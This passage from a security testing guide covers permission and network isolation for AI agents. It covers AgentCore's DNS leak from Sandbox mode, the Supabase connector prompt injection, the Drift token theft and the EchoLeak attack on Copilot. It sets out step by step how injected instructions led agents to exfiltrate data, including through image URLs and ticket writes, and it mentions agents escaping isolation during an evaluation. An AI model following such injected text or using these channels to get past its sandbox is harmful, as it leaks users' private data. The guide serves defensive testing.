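AWS now recommends the AgentCore CLI instead of the starter toolkit for new projects. An earlier version of AWS's *runtime permissions* instructions gave the same warning about the CLI's policies as about the toolkit's roles. By November 2026, AWS advised using broad deployment permissions only for development and testing, and explained that no single least-privilege policy fits every project.

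AWS's published sample role no longer has wildcard permissions for memories, interpreters and other agents, but it can still download every software image in the account. An agent needs its own image to start, and AWS shows how to limit downloads to that image for production. The sample doesn't show what permissions an existing agent has, because roles that the old toolkit created keep theirs until somebody changes them. A company that deployed an agent in early 2026 may still have the wildcards.

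### Checks for any default identity

The same checks work on other cloud platforms, though the settings have different names. The tester needs a test project with two harmless agents, a decoy file and no real data.

1. Find out which identity the agent runs under. On Google's platform, a field called `effectiveIdentity` shows this, and on AgentCore it is the runtime's execution role.
2. List every other agent and program that uses the identity. A custom service account can have the same problem as Google's default if the company attaches it to all its agents.
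3. Export the identity's permissions, including those the provider granted. Google's console has a separate checkbox to display these. Look for wildcards and for roles that apply to a whole project or account.
4. Compare the token's scopes with the permissions. Report a broad scope without a matching permission as a weakness, but not as access.
5. Use the identity to request the decoy file, the other agent's memory and the other agent's software image. Each request should fail, while the same request for the agent's own resources should succeed if its task requires them.
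6. Try to call the other agent and every interpreter that the task does not need. For each call that works, add the permissions of the identity behind it to the agent's total.
7. Check whether a script in the runtime can obtain a token, without saving the token in the report. If it can, and the plan permits it, present the token from another computer to see whether the service refuses it.
8. Sign in as an employee with few permissions and try to change the agent's code, attach a stronger role to it or open a command line in its runtime.

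The eighth check matters on AWS as well as Google. According to AWS, a ready-made policy for AgentCore developers lets a developer attach any role whose name contains "BedrockAgentCore". The toolkit's roles have such names, so a developer with this policy might be able to give a new agent a more powerful agent's role.

AWS's sample role also allows the agent to obtain a token for a user by supplying that user's identifier, without proof that the user has signed in. AWS recommends explicitly denying this in production when the application can use signed login tokens instead. To check whether it is denied, a tester can sign in as one fictitious user and have the agent's code request a token for another.

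To replace an agent's broad default permissions, the company creates a separate identity for the agent and grants it the permissions on the task list, limited to individually named resources. On Google Cloud, the company can also set a boundary that limits which resources an agent can use, even if someone grants it more permissions later. After the usual retest, the tester deploys a new agent with the default settings, because fixing one agent's identity does not change the permissions the platform gives new agents by default.

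## Testing the network isolation of AgentCore's code sandbox

If an attacker takes over an agent with a broad role, a sandbox with no outside connection might still keep data from leaving. AWS described the "Sandbox mode" of AgentCore's code interpreter as providing "complete isolation with no external access". In spring 2026, two security companies reported that code in the sandbox could exchange data with the internet by looking up domain names.

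BeyondTrust published the first report, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries*, on 16 March 2026. It describes work by the company's research group, Phantom Labs. Unit 42 found the same fault independently, during the research that uncovered AgentCore's wildcard roles.

### How a name lookup can carry data out

Computers send network traffic to numerical addresses, so a program must look up the address of example.com before connecting to it. The program sends a query to a resolver, a server that looks up names for many programs. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it forwards the query to a name server that the domain's owner has chosen. This is the Domain Name System (DNS).

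When a program in a sandbox looks up a domain name, a DNS resolver outside the sandbox forwards the name to the domain's name server. The program can put data in the name for the domain's owner to read, and the owner can send data back in the answer. A firewall that blocks all web traffic from the sandbox does not stop this exchange, because the resolver has its own connection to the internet.

Each lookup can carry only a short piece of text, so copying a large database this way is slow. But passwords and access tokens are short, and a patient attacker can make many lookups.

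### What the two teams observed

Unit 42 first looked up the name of an AWS service, which was expected to work. It then looked up an unrelated public website, and the sandbox returned an address. Finally, the team looked up a name containing a harmless marker under its own domain. The query immediately appeared in the log of the team's name server, from an Amazon address.

BeyondTrust's first test shows why testers need to monitor the receiving server. The team told the interpreter to contact a server they were monitoring. The command seemed to fail inside the sandbox, but the name lookup had reached the server. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* suggests checking whether a tool has internet access by trying to fetch a public web page. That attempt would also have failed in Sandbox mode, so a tester who relied on it alone would have wrongly reported that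 the sandbox was isolated.

AWS asked BeyondTrust to demonstrate two-way communication. By October 2025, the researchers could type commands into the sandbox from outside and read made-up customer records and keys from a storage bucket they had set up for the test. They ran their own code in their own account. In their attack scenario, the code arrives in an uploaded spreadsheet, like those that workshops send to Marlow's agent. It could also arrive in one of the interpreter's more than 270 third-party packages.

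In the runtime's metadata, Unit 42 found a link for uploading logs to S3, Amazon's file storage service. This suggested why the sandbox could look up names, since a program normally has to look up S3's name before it can connect. AWS later confirmed that it had enabled lookups so that S3 would work.

### AWS's decision and the later fix

When BeyondTrust reported the fault, customers could not yet run the interpreter in their own private network. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, Browser, and Code Interpreter add support for VPC* (2025) announced that option more than three weeks later. The date of Unit 42's publication comes from *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026), an account of one cloud engineer's tests. The other dates come from the companies.

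| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the fault, with an initial severity score of 8.1 out of 10 |
| 25 September | AWS announces private-network support for the interpreter |
| 1 November | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix "due to other factors", and Unit 42 reports the same fault |
| 23 December | AWS decides to change its documentation instead of fixing the fault |
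| 30 December | AWS gives the fault a severity score of 7.5 |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its report |
| 7 April | Unit 42 publishes its report |
| 15 April | AWS closes the route, according to BeyondTrust |

AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". In its documentation, it now promised "limited external network access" and, in the version Unit 42 quotes, stated that the interpreter could perform DNS resolution. AWS advised customers who needed complete isolation to use the private-network mode.

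The new wording was accurate, but it did not protect customers who had already chosen Sandbox mode because of the old wording. The need for S3 also doesn't fully justify the original design, because S3 did not depend on lookups of unrelated names. When Gebala tested Sandbox mode in AWS's Frankfurt region on 26 April, lookups of outside names failed, but AWS names still resolved and the connection to S3 still worked. AWS may have had other engineering reasons for the delay, since it had already tried one fix and withdrawn it.

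Gebala's result is consistent with BeyondTrust's date for the fix, but it comes from one person testing in one region. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* list 20 changes for April 2026, but not this one. AWS's page on the network modes, *Resource management*, states that Sandbox mode can access S3 and no longer mentions name lookups. According to Gebala, the fault also never received a CVE number, the identifier that vulnerability scanners use to recognize known flaws. A company therefore has to test its own sandbox to know whether it is closed.

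### A role that reads one bucket and a role that reads them all

Neither severity score could reflect the interpreter's role, which varies by customer and determines how much data a leak exposes. As on Vertex AI, any code in the runtime can get the role's credentials from the metadata service. This is true in every network mode, according to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

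Suppose Marlow ran its scripts in AgentCore's interpreter and kept the workshops' spreadsheets in one of 30 storage buckets. An attacker who got code into the sandbox would have the following options.

| | Role reads the spreadsheet bucket | Role reads all 30 buckets and the company's stored passwords |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside names resolve** | The attacker can copy the spreadsheets | The attacker can copy every file, and can take the role's credentials out and use them to read the passwords |
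| **Outside names blocked** | The attacker can open the spreadsheets but needs another way to get them out, such as the agent's reply | The attacker can open every file but needs another way to get them out |

Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that the interpreter's sandbox can connect to S3 but not to AWS's other services, so most of a broad role's permissions are useless inside it. However, someone who takes the credentials out can use those permissions from another computer until the credentials expire. This is why the passwords appear only in the top right cell. The network fault therefore exposes more than the files a script can open in the sandbox.

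Some customers probably had a role like the one on the right. BeyondTrust reports that the default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket in the account and had full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and all secrets in its password store. Several parts of AgentCore can also share one role, so an interpreter that only adds up spreadsheet columns can end up with the password access that a gateway, which connects agents to outside tools, may need. Unit 42 adds that customers often trusted the isolation and gave sandboxed interpreters permissions they would never have given to one with internet access. If so, the promise of isolation increased the eventual damage.

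AWS's sample policy allows reading and writing in one named bucket. AWS also advises giving the interpreter's role no more permissions than the people who can use the interpreter have, because they could otherwise gain extra access through it.

### What the private-network mode changes

A virtual private cloud (VPC) is a private network within AWS whose rules the customer sets. In VPC mode, AWS gives the interpreter an address in this network. By default, the interpreter can then communicate with other systems in the VPC but not with the internet. The customer still has to configure several things:

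- Security groups, which are firewall rules for a network connection, should allow only the destinations the task requires. Agents with the same subnets and security groups share a connection, so a destination opened for one is open to all of them.
- Routes decide whether traffic can leave the VPC. AWS's setup steps for the interpreter recommend subnets with a NAT gateway, which provides outbound internet access. A company whose scripts don't need the internet should leave it out.
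- VPC endpoints are private connections to AWS services. The S3 endpoint can have its own policy, which limits the buckets that anyone can use through it.

A company could do all of this correctly and still leave name lookups open. AWS's *Secure your Amazon VPC DNS resolution* explains that Amazon's resolver answers queries even if the VPC has no internet connection, and that security groups do not apply to those queries. Gebala confirmed this with an interpreter in a VPC that had no route out, which could look up Google's address but could not connect to it. He did not set up a name server to receive data, so his test showed that outside lookups worked but did not demonstrate a leak. On the day of his test, VPC mode, which AWS recommended for complete isolation, let through lookups that Sandbox mode blocked.

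To close the gap, the customer has to add Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, a separate AWS service that filters DNS lookups by name. AWS recommended it to Unit 42 as protection against this kind of leak. The firewall allows every name by default, so the customer needs a list of permitted names and a rule that blocks all others. When Gebala set this up and repeated the test, the outside lookup failed and AWS names still resolved.

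According to AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works*, DNS Firewall filters only domain names, so it doesn't stop a script from connecting directly to an IP address. It also filters only the queries that go through Amazon's resolver, so the security group has to stop scripts from using a different one. If the firewall stops responding, lookups are blocked by default, but AWS's *DNS Firewall VPC configuration* describes a setting that lets them through. A tester should look up that setting, since an ordinary test would not reveal it.

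AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* lists security groups, endpoints and routes among the customer's responsibilities. It also describes permission rules that prevent employees from deploying an agent outside approved networks. An inventory of interpreters can also miss one that is in use. Gebala found that AWS's ready-made interpreter did not appear when he listed the interpreters in his account programmatically, so an agent may be using it even if the list is empty.

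### What to check from inside a runtime

The connection tests at Marlow covered 12 known destinations. The AgentCore findings point to routes that such a list can miss on any cloud platform.

To test name lookups, the tester needs their own domain and name server, and the company's permission to use them. From inside the runtime, the tester first looks up a name that the task requires, which should work, and then a unique, meaningless name under the test domain. The test passes only if the second query never reaches the tester's name server. Looking up a popular website would give weaker evidence, because a resolver may have cached the address and answer without sending anything out. As at Marlow, the first lookup guards against false passes caused by a faulty setup. Gebala's first three attempts to run code in VPC mode, for example, timed out only because a firewall rule was missing.

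The tester should request the metadata address both from a script and through any tool that fetches web addresses. Unit 42 found that AgentCore originally returned credentials in response to a simple request, so an attacker might have obtained them through an agent that could fetch a page but not run code. Since 14 February 2026, newly deployed agents have required a session token first. This makes it harder to attack through a fetching tool, but a script can request the token itself. If the scripts don't need AWS services, BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* recommends creating the interpreter without a role, which leaves no role credentials to steal. The tester should also use the fetching tool to try to reach localhost, the address a machine uses to contact itself. AWS runs a management server there in each agent runtime, and unauthorized access to it can give someone a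 command line within that session.

Internal zones matter more after a move to VPC mode, which is partly meant to let agents reach private databases and internal services. The Sandbox mode that Gebala tested could connect only to S3. A company that moves an interpreter into a VPC to prevent leaks may therefore give a hijacked script a path to the payroll database, unless the security groups block it. For scripts that need only S3, the repaired Sandbox mode may be the better choice.

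To test the storage endpoint, the tester tries to read from and write a harmless file to three buckets: the permitted one, another of the company's, and a test bucket in a different AWS account. The tests must include attempts with a credential other than the role's, because the role's permissions restrict only requests made with the role's own credentials. A script that found a key like Marlow's forgotten one could use that key's permissions instead. An endpoint policy that names the permitted buckets applies whichever credential the script uses.

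The tester repeats the connection tests over IPv6, the newer address format, because firewalls and routing tables often have separate rules for it and the older format, IPv4. The route for all outbound traffic in AWS's instructions, 0.0.0.0/0, covers only IPv4, so an administrator who blocks it may have left an IPv6 route open. A service may also answer at both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address. If the runtime has no IPv6 connection, the tester records that, since a later network change could add one.

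Finally, the tester checks what each service available to the runtime can reach. In AgentCore, the problem was the resolver. An internal package server can create the same problem if it downloads from the public internet on request, and so can a tool that previews web pages or a monitoring system that sends messages to outside addresses. From inside the runtime, the tester tries to make each service contact a server the tester controls, then checks that server's log. Isolation can fail even at a leading AI company. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

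If a permitted service has more access than the task needs, the company can restrict the service or give the agent a separate copy with fewer connections. For example, a package server for agents could hold only packages the company has already approved and be unable to fetch new ones.

### What segmentation cannot stop

Even perfect segmentation leaves the agent with access to the services it needs for its work. A firewall rule can allow traffic to S3, but it can't distinguish a script that overwrites a price list to correct an error from one that does so to sabotage the company. If another program later reads the price list, the damage spreads through permitted connections.

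Filtering by domain name has a similar weakness when many customers share a service. A company may have to allow a code-hosting site because its own repositories are there, but an attacker can open an account on the same site. Both accounts use the same domain name, so a name-based rule cannot separate them. Some services offer controls that can, such as S3's endpoint policies. Otherwise, the company may need a proxy that inspects each request. Even then, an agent allowed to publish to the company's own public repository could put confidential data there.

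Segmentation is still worth the effort because restricted egress slowed NVIDIA's testers. Narrow permissions limit what the agent can do in a permitted service, but the company needs logs to detect the misuse they still allow. BeyondTrust found that AWS's audit log records the creation of an interpreter by default, but not the sessions in which someone uses it. The company has to turn on session logging, and enable a further setting to record the code. VPC flow logs, which record network traffic, leave out queries to Amazon's resolver, so the company also has to turn on query logging to detect suspicious lookups.

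The company can also limit the data and permissions available for misuse. In the example, Marlow could have its own software copy one customer's spreadsheet into a new sandbox, run the script and collect the result. The interpreter would then need no role and no access to the storage bucket. A malicious spreadsheet could still make the script produce a wrong list of part numbers, but the script would have no other customer's data to read.

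## How the breadth of a credential sets the damage: the Supabase connector and the Drift tokens

Marlow's script could process a spreadsheet without access to a database, but a support agent has to look up customers. The credential it uses for the lookup determines how many records an attacker can get from one successful injection. In mid-2025, security researchers demonstrated this with a coding agent that held a key to a whole database. Weeks later, intruders stole a chat agent's tokens from the company that ran it and used them to copy data from the systems of that company's customers.

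### A support ticket and a key to the whole database

Supabase hosts databases for app developers, and its MCP connector lets an agent query and change them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes how the security company General Analysis attacked such a setup. The researchers connected a database to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and put instructions in a text field that customers could fill in. When a developer used the agent to read the field, the agent fetched private data from the database and wrote it back to the field, where the attacker could see it.

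In the researchers' scenario, the developer had asked only for a list of the latest support tickets. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes General Analysis's explanation that the agent worked through a role called `service_role`, which ignores the database's row-level rules. The agent could therefore read private data that the attacker's own login could not.

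PostgreSQL, the database software that Supabase uses, can decide row by row who may read or change a table. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that the database makes two checks. Grants determine whether a role may perform an operation, such as reading, on the table at all. Policies determine which rows the operation covers, and the database applies them by adding a condition to the query. Suppose a policy lets customers read only their own accounts. In simplified form, this is what happens when Anna's app asks for the whole table:

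```
Request:    select * from accounts
Executed:   select * from accounts where customer_id = 'anna'
```

PostgreSQL skips the second check for superusers, roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute and, normally, the table's owner. Supabase's `service_role` is exempt too, which is useful for a program that sends monthly invoices and has to read every account. Supabase's *Securing your data* tells developers to use the role's key only on their own servers. But unlike the invoicing program, which always runs the same queries, an agent writes its own after reading the tickets.

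Supabase disputed the claim that its connector bypasses row-level security. It said that the rules "remain fully enforced", but conceded that the connector had run at a higher privilege in this case. Both statements are correct, because the database enforced its rules and those rules exempted the agent's role. A tester therefore has to check which role the agent uses, as well as whether row-level security is on.

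### When a refusal looks like an empty result

Row rules also complicate negative tests. If a role lacks a grant, the database returns an error. But if a policy hides a row from the agent, the query succeeds and returns nothing, as it would if the row did not exist. A tester at Marlow would therefore find no refusal in the log. The tester has to confirm through another account that Ben's record exists, then request it with the agent's identity and check that no rows come back.

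A forbidden change can fail just as silently, with the database reporting that it changed zero rows. Supabase advises developers to read the record afterward to confirm it is intact.

The tests should include views, which are saved queries that programs can use like tables. By default, views in PostgreSQL bypass the row rules of the tables beneath them, so a "customer overview" view could show the agent every customer even if the accounts table is well protected. Some policies also rely on information in the user's login token, such as team membership, so someone removed from a team still counts as a member until the token is refreshed.

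### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to access private data, read text that an attacker may have written, and send data back to the attacker. In this attack, the ticket contained the attacker's instructions, `service_role` gave the agent access to the data, and permission to write to the ticket let it send the data back. The Supabase connector provided all three abilities, so the attack did not require a second tool.

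The attack needed untrusted text, access to private data and permission to write, and removing any one of these would have stopped it. The untrusted text had to stay because the developer wanted to read tickets. Listing the tickets didn't require the other two, so the developer could have removed both without losing anything.

### Supabase's response and the current defaults

In a response published on 16 September 2025, Supabase said that no customer had reported a data leak through the connector, and that the problem affects any tool through which a language model can repeatedly query private data. Supabase had already made the connector wrap query results in a warning telling the model not to follow instructions found in them. It had tested the warning on less capable models, which are easier to manipulate, and had experimented with models that detect dangerous content. These measures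 reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Supabase's main advice was to never connect an agent directly to production data. Its reason was that many people who build apps with AI work alone, have no security team and develop on the live database. These people are also the least likely to maintain the separate test database that the advice requires.

Supabase has since relaxed this advice. Its current setup instructions allow a production connection when the task requires evidence from production, provided that the developer limits the connection to one project, turns on read-only mode and enables only the necessary tool groups.

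None of those limits applies unless the developer selects it. If the developer doesn't pick a project, the agent can reach all of them. Every tool group the connection supports is on except file storage. These include tools that run database queries and tools that deploy code to Supabase's servers. Deployed code might give an attacker another way to send data out. Supabase recommends read-only mode and a single project "by default" in its instructions, but the connector works without either.

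A newer feature asks for confirmation when it detects that the agent is about to run a destructive database command. The attack that General Analysis demonstrated might not trigger this request, because reading a table is not destructive and adding text to a ticket probably doesn't count either. Supabase also warns that some editors can answer the request automatically.

Developers can also narrow the token. Until August 2026, a personal access token could do anything its owner's account could do, in every project. Supabase (2026) then introduced tokens limited to selected projects and permissions, although these did not work with the MCP connector at first. Tokens created in the dashboard are now scoped by default, and Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission that each of the connector's tools needs. It also includes two ready-made tests of a token with permission to read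 one project's settings. The token can read those settings, but it receives an error when it requests a description of the database.

The scopes distinguish between projects and types of resource, but not between rows, so a token that can query the customer database can query every customer's rows. To restrict an agent to one customer, the company needs a row rule and a database login that the rule applies to. Supabase offers a separate connector that works through an app's ordinary data interface, where the row rules can apply to the signed-in user. Supabase says developers should not give the main connector to customers, because it runs with the developer's permissions.

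### Calculating the expected damage

Suppose an invented company has 50,000 customers, with one record each, and an injection in a ticket succeeds 2% of the time. The expected number of records exposed per attempt is:

expected records = chance of success × records the credential can read

| Situation | Calculation | Expected records per attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Administrative key | 0.02 × 50,000 | 1,000 |
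| Administrative key, with a model that halves the success rate | 0.01 × 50,000 | 500 |
| Token limited to the ticket's own customer | 0.02 × 1 | 0.02 |

The company would need a success rate of one in 2.5 million to get from 1,000 to 0.02 with a better model alone. Nobody could practically confirm such a rate, because it would take about 7.5 million runs without a success by the method used for Marlow's 60 clean runs.

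Even 0.02 is an overestimate for the simplest attack, in which the attacker opens the ticket, because the only record available is the attacker's own. Another customer's record is at risk only if the attacker gets text into that customer's message, as with the forwarded email in the first example.

### What happens over many attempts

An attacker can send more than one ticket, but multiplying 1,000 by the number of tickets soon gives more records than the company has. After the first success with an administrative key, everything is already exposed. If *n* attempts are independent, the expected number of different records exposed is:

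50,000 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

With the narrow token, each ticket puts at most one record at risk. The last column assumes the attacker gets instructions into a different customer's messages each time.

| Attempts | Administrative key, 2% | Administrative key, 1% | One customer per ticket, 2% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.02 |
| 100 | about 43,400 | about 31,700 | 2 |
| 1,000 | almost 50,000 | almost 50,000 | 20 |

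Halving the success rate halves the expected loss from a single attempt, but it reduces the loss by only about 27% after 100 attempts and by almost nothing after 1,000. It mainly delays a successful attack, which is useful if somebody at the company is watching the tickets. The narrow token still protects nearly all the customers after 1,000 attempts.

These figures depend on the attempts being independent. At the other extreme, an attacker might have a single trick that works every time against 2% of companies and never against the rest. Repeating it would not compromise any more companies, and halving the share of vulnerable companies would halve the expected loss however often the attacker tried. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes.

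The calculation also assumes that one success exposes every record the key can read, but an agent may not be able to pass on that much at once. One of Supabase's tools, for example, returns about 1 MB of rows per call. At 200 bytes per record, that is some 5,000 customers, so the attacker would need ten calls for the whole table. Needing several calls could give the company time to notice, but someone who obtains the key itself can bypass the agent's tools.

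### A read-only key and a narrow key

So far the calculation has counted only the records an attacker can read. With an administrative key, an attacker could also alter addresses to redirect deliveries, or delete the table. A read-only key prevents this and so protects the data's integrity, but it does little for confidentiality because the attacker can still read as much as before.

| Credential | Records an attacker can read | Records an attacker can change |
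|---|---:|---:|
| Administrative key | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Read-only key to the whole database | 50,000 | 0 |
| Read and write, ticket's customer only | 1 | 1 |
| Read-only, ticket's customer only | 1 | 0 |

A company that could make only one change might reasonably choose the third row over the second, because the theft of 50,000 names and addresses can't be undone. A good backup can restore altered addresses, though some parcels may already have gone to the wrong place.

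Willison points out that read-only mode would have stopped the attack on the Supabase agent, because the data left through a write to the ticket. Supabase calls prompt injection the "number one concern" even in read-only mode. These positions are compatible because read-only mode blocks that write, but the agent still reads the private data. If Cursor's agent can also open web pages or post to a public code repository, it can send the data out that way. Marlow's agent could send it out in a reply to the customer.

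A tester should also check what "read-only" means in the database being tested. Supabase's read-only mode runs queries as a separate PostgreSQL user without permission to write. Other settings determine whether row rules apply to that user, so the tester has to check it for the BYPASSRLS attribute too. PostgreSQL also has functions that run with the rights of the user who created them. If the read-only user is allowed to call one that writes data, a query that looks like a read could change data. The tester can try this with a harmless function on a copy of the database.

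### Several tools and damage that does not scale

The calculation is misleading if the company counts only one credential. Suppose the agent has the narrow database token but can also search a shared mailbox with letters from 8,000 customers. The expected exposure is then at least 0.02 × 8,000, or 160 people per attempt, and the narrow token hardly affects the total. The tester has to count everyone whose data the agent can reach through any of its tools, counting each person once.

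An agent can also combine tools, such as file search and messaging. Before relying on a read-only database key, the company should therefore check whether another tool, such as email, could send the data out.

Some damage depends little on the number of records. If one customer is hiding from a violent former partner, leaking that customer's address could do more harm than leaking thousands of others. An attacker who deletes the database stops the whole company's work, however many customers it has. A support ticket may contain a password to a different system, which could let the attacker do damage there too.

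An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. With the administrative key, the company in this model loses nothing in 98 attempts out of 100 and all 50,000 records in the other two, which averages to 1,000 records per attempt. A company that could survive losing 1,000 records might not survive losing all 50,000, so it has reason to pay more for a narrow token than the averages alone would justify.

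### The theft of the Drift tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. When a company connects a service, Drift receives an OAuth token for its account there.

Between March and June 2025, an intruder accessed Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code from several repositories, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarizes an investigation by Google's security firm Mandiant. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens that customers had issued to Drift.

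*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, reports that from 8 to 18 August the intruder counted each customer's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported large volumes of data. One query could return up to 10,000 support cases. Google believes the main aim was to find more credentials, because the intruder searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

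The intruder sent the stolen tokens directly to Salesforce, much as Marlow's tester sent requests without involving the model. The theft involved no prompt injection, and the chat agent's model had no part in it, although a headline such as CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI agent* could suggest that the agent did something wrong.

The case is still useful for judging how much a credential's breadth matters. In the formula above, a working stolen token makes the chance of success 100%, however well the model resists manipulation, so the damage depends only on what the token gives access to.

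### Why some Drift customers lost less

The same vendor lost many companies' tokens, but those companies had connected Drift to different systems. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, and reports that its Salesforce environment was confirmed unaffected. Its Secureworks business had removed Drift and all its connections in April, four months before the thefts. Many companies leave a tool's access in place after they stop using it.

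Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce data was unaffected but that the Drift Email connection had exposed one email account. Google found that the intruder used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and could not have opened any account whose owner had not connected it to Drift. A token for a company's whole mail system would have exposed every employee's mail.

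The intruder took business contact details and basic information from support cases at LiveRamp, a data company. LiveRamp found no sign that the intruder had taken any keys, and it rated the overall risk as low. Another company that lost the same number of support cases could have faced a much higher risk if its customers had pasted passwords into them.

These companies reported on themselves and had an interest in reassuring their customers. They also differ in ways other than their Drift connections, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than an experiment would. The limit on the email tokens is better evidence, because it follows from how the access worked and because Google, which runs the mail service, reported it.

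### What narrower scopes would have changed

A sales chat agent might need to check whether a visitor's company is already a customer and who manages the account, but it probably doesn't need access to thousands of support cases. If the Salesforce user behind the connection had been unable to open cases, the intruder would still have stolen contact details and sales data, but not the passwords that customers had sent to support. This would have reduced the damage beyond Salesforce.

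The company also has to know every connection it has made. Salesloft first said that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, after finding the email thefts, Google advised all Drift customers to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, so companies that had checked only Salesforce had to check their other Drift connections too.

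### Restricting where a token works

Salesloft says all legitimate traffic from Drift's integrations should come from a known set of network addresses. The intruder's requests came from elsewhere, including the anonymizing network Tor and servers rented from cloud companies. A customer's Salesforce account that accepted Drift's tokens only from the published addresses would have rejected those requests.

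An address restriction would probably have been the most effective single measure against the theft as it happened. It might not have stopped the theft altogether, because the intruder had access to Drift's AWS environment and could have tried to send requests from there. That would have been harder, and Salesloft might have noticed sooner. The restriction does nothing against a prompt injection, since the hijacked agent sends its requests from the correct address. It suits a vendor with fixed servers better than a coding agent on an employee's laptop.

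Network segmentation at Salesloft could not make up for the breadth of the Drift tokens. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in the environment of Salesloft's main product and confirmed that it was technically separated from Drift's. But the tokens opened systems at other companies, outside any zone that Salesloft controlled.

### How much faster revocation would have helped

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known thefts and two days after the last, too late to stop any of the exports that Google describes. If the thefts had been spread evenly over the 11 days from 8 to 18 August, revoking the tokens at the end of the second day would have spared roughly four fifths of the victims. Neither Google nor Salesloft has published a daily breakdown of the thefts, and the intruder may have taken the most valuable data first.

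Even a response within hours might have been too slow for any one company, since a program can export many records in that time. Short-lived access tokens would not have solved the problem either, because the intruder had also stolen refresh tokens. Salesloft had a better opportunity in the spring, when the intruder was already in its GitHub account and the tokens might have been kept safe if it had discovered the intrusion and replaced the exposed credentials.

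Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys, but customers who had connected Drift with fixed API keys had to cancel each key themselves at the service that issued it. Canceling Drift's access did not cancel an AWS key that the intruder had found in a support case, so Google told affected companies to search their records for secrets and replace those too.

A company can test its own side of the connection, though not how well the vendor guards its tokens. The tester needs a Salesforce test account and the vendor's agreement. The tester first presents a test token from an IP address outside the vendor's list, which Salesforce should refuse. A request for a support case from a permitted address should also fail if the integration does not need cases. The tester then asks the company's staff to revoke the connection and measures the time until both the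 access token and the refresh token stop working. The search for passwords in old support cases can happen at the same time, since it does not need the vendor's cooperation.

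## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the question of whose permissions an agent should hold

A company can list in advance which Salesforce records a sales chat agent needs, but it can't easily do this for an office assistant that answers whatever an employee asks. Such assistants can therefore often read everything the employee can. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office software, works this way. In 2025, researchers showed that an outsider could make it leak confidential data without it opening any file its user wasn't allowed to open.

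### How EchoLeak worked

Before answering a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and gives the relevant passages to the model. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, turned this search against the user. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything. In outline, the attack went as follows:

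1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. The search picks out the email as relevant and passes it to the model along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential text into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image through a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot's web page is allowed to contact.
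5. The Teams service requests the image from the attacker's server, which records the address and the confidential text in it.

The attack could leak anything the model had received, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had found for the question. A similar Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, still required the victim to click a link, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

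### Which protections held and which failed

The identity boundary held. Only employees could use Copilot, so the attacker could not ask it anything directly, and it read only what the employee could read. As Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out, it also could not send emails on its own. Four other protections failed:

| Protection | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | Keep attackers' instructions away from the model | The email read like a request to a colleague and never mentioned AI |
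| Link removal | Delete outside web addresses from answers | The filter did not recognize every way of writing a link |
| List of permitted image sources | Stop the browser from contacting unknown servers | It blocked direct requests, but a permitted Microsoft service passed them on |
| Source references | Show the user which documents an answer draws on | The model followed an instruction to leave the email out |

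The list of image sources was part of the network boundary. It failed much as AgentCore's sandbox did, through a permitted service, which in AgentCore's case was a name resolver.

Ravia calls the attack a "scope violation" because an outsider's text made the model use internal data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few rights getting one with more rights to open files for it, which makes Copilot a confused deputy. File permissions determine who may open a document, but not whose text may influence an answer that draws on it.

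Reddy and Gujral propose a rule under which Copilot would answer from internal sources by default, use outside emails only when the user asks for them, and not mix the two without authorization. They worked from published accounts and tested neither the attack nor the rule, so they cannot say how often the rule would interfere with ordinary work. A salesperson, for example, often needs a customer's email and the internal price list in the same answer.

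### Microsoft's fix

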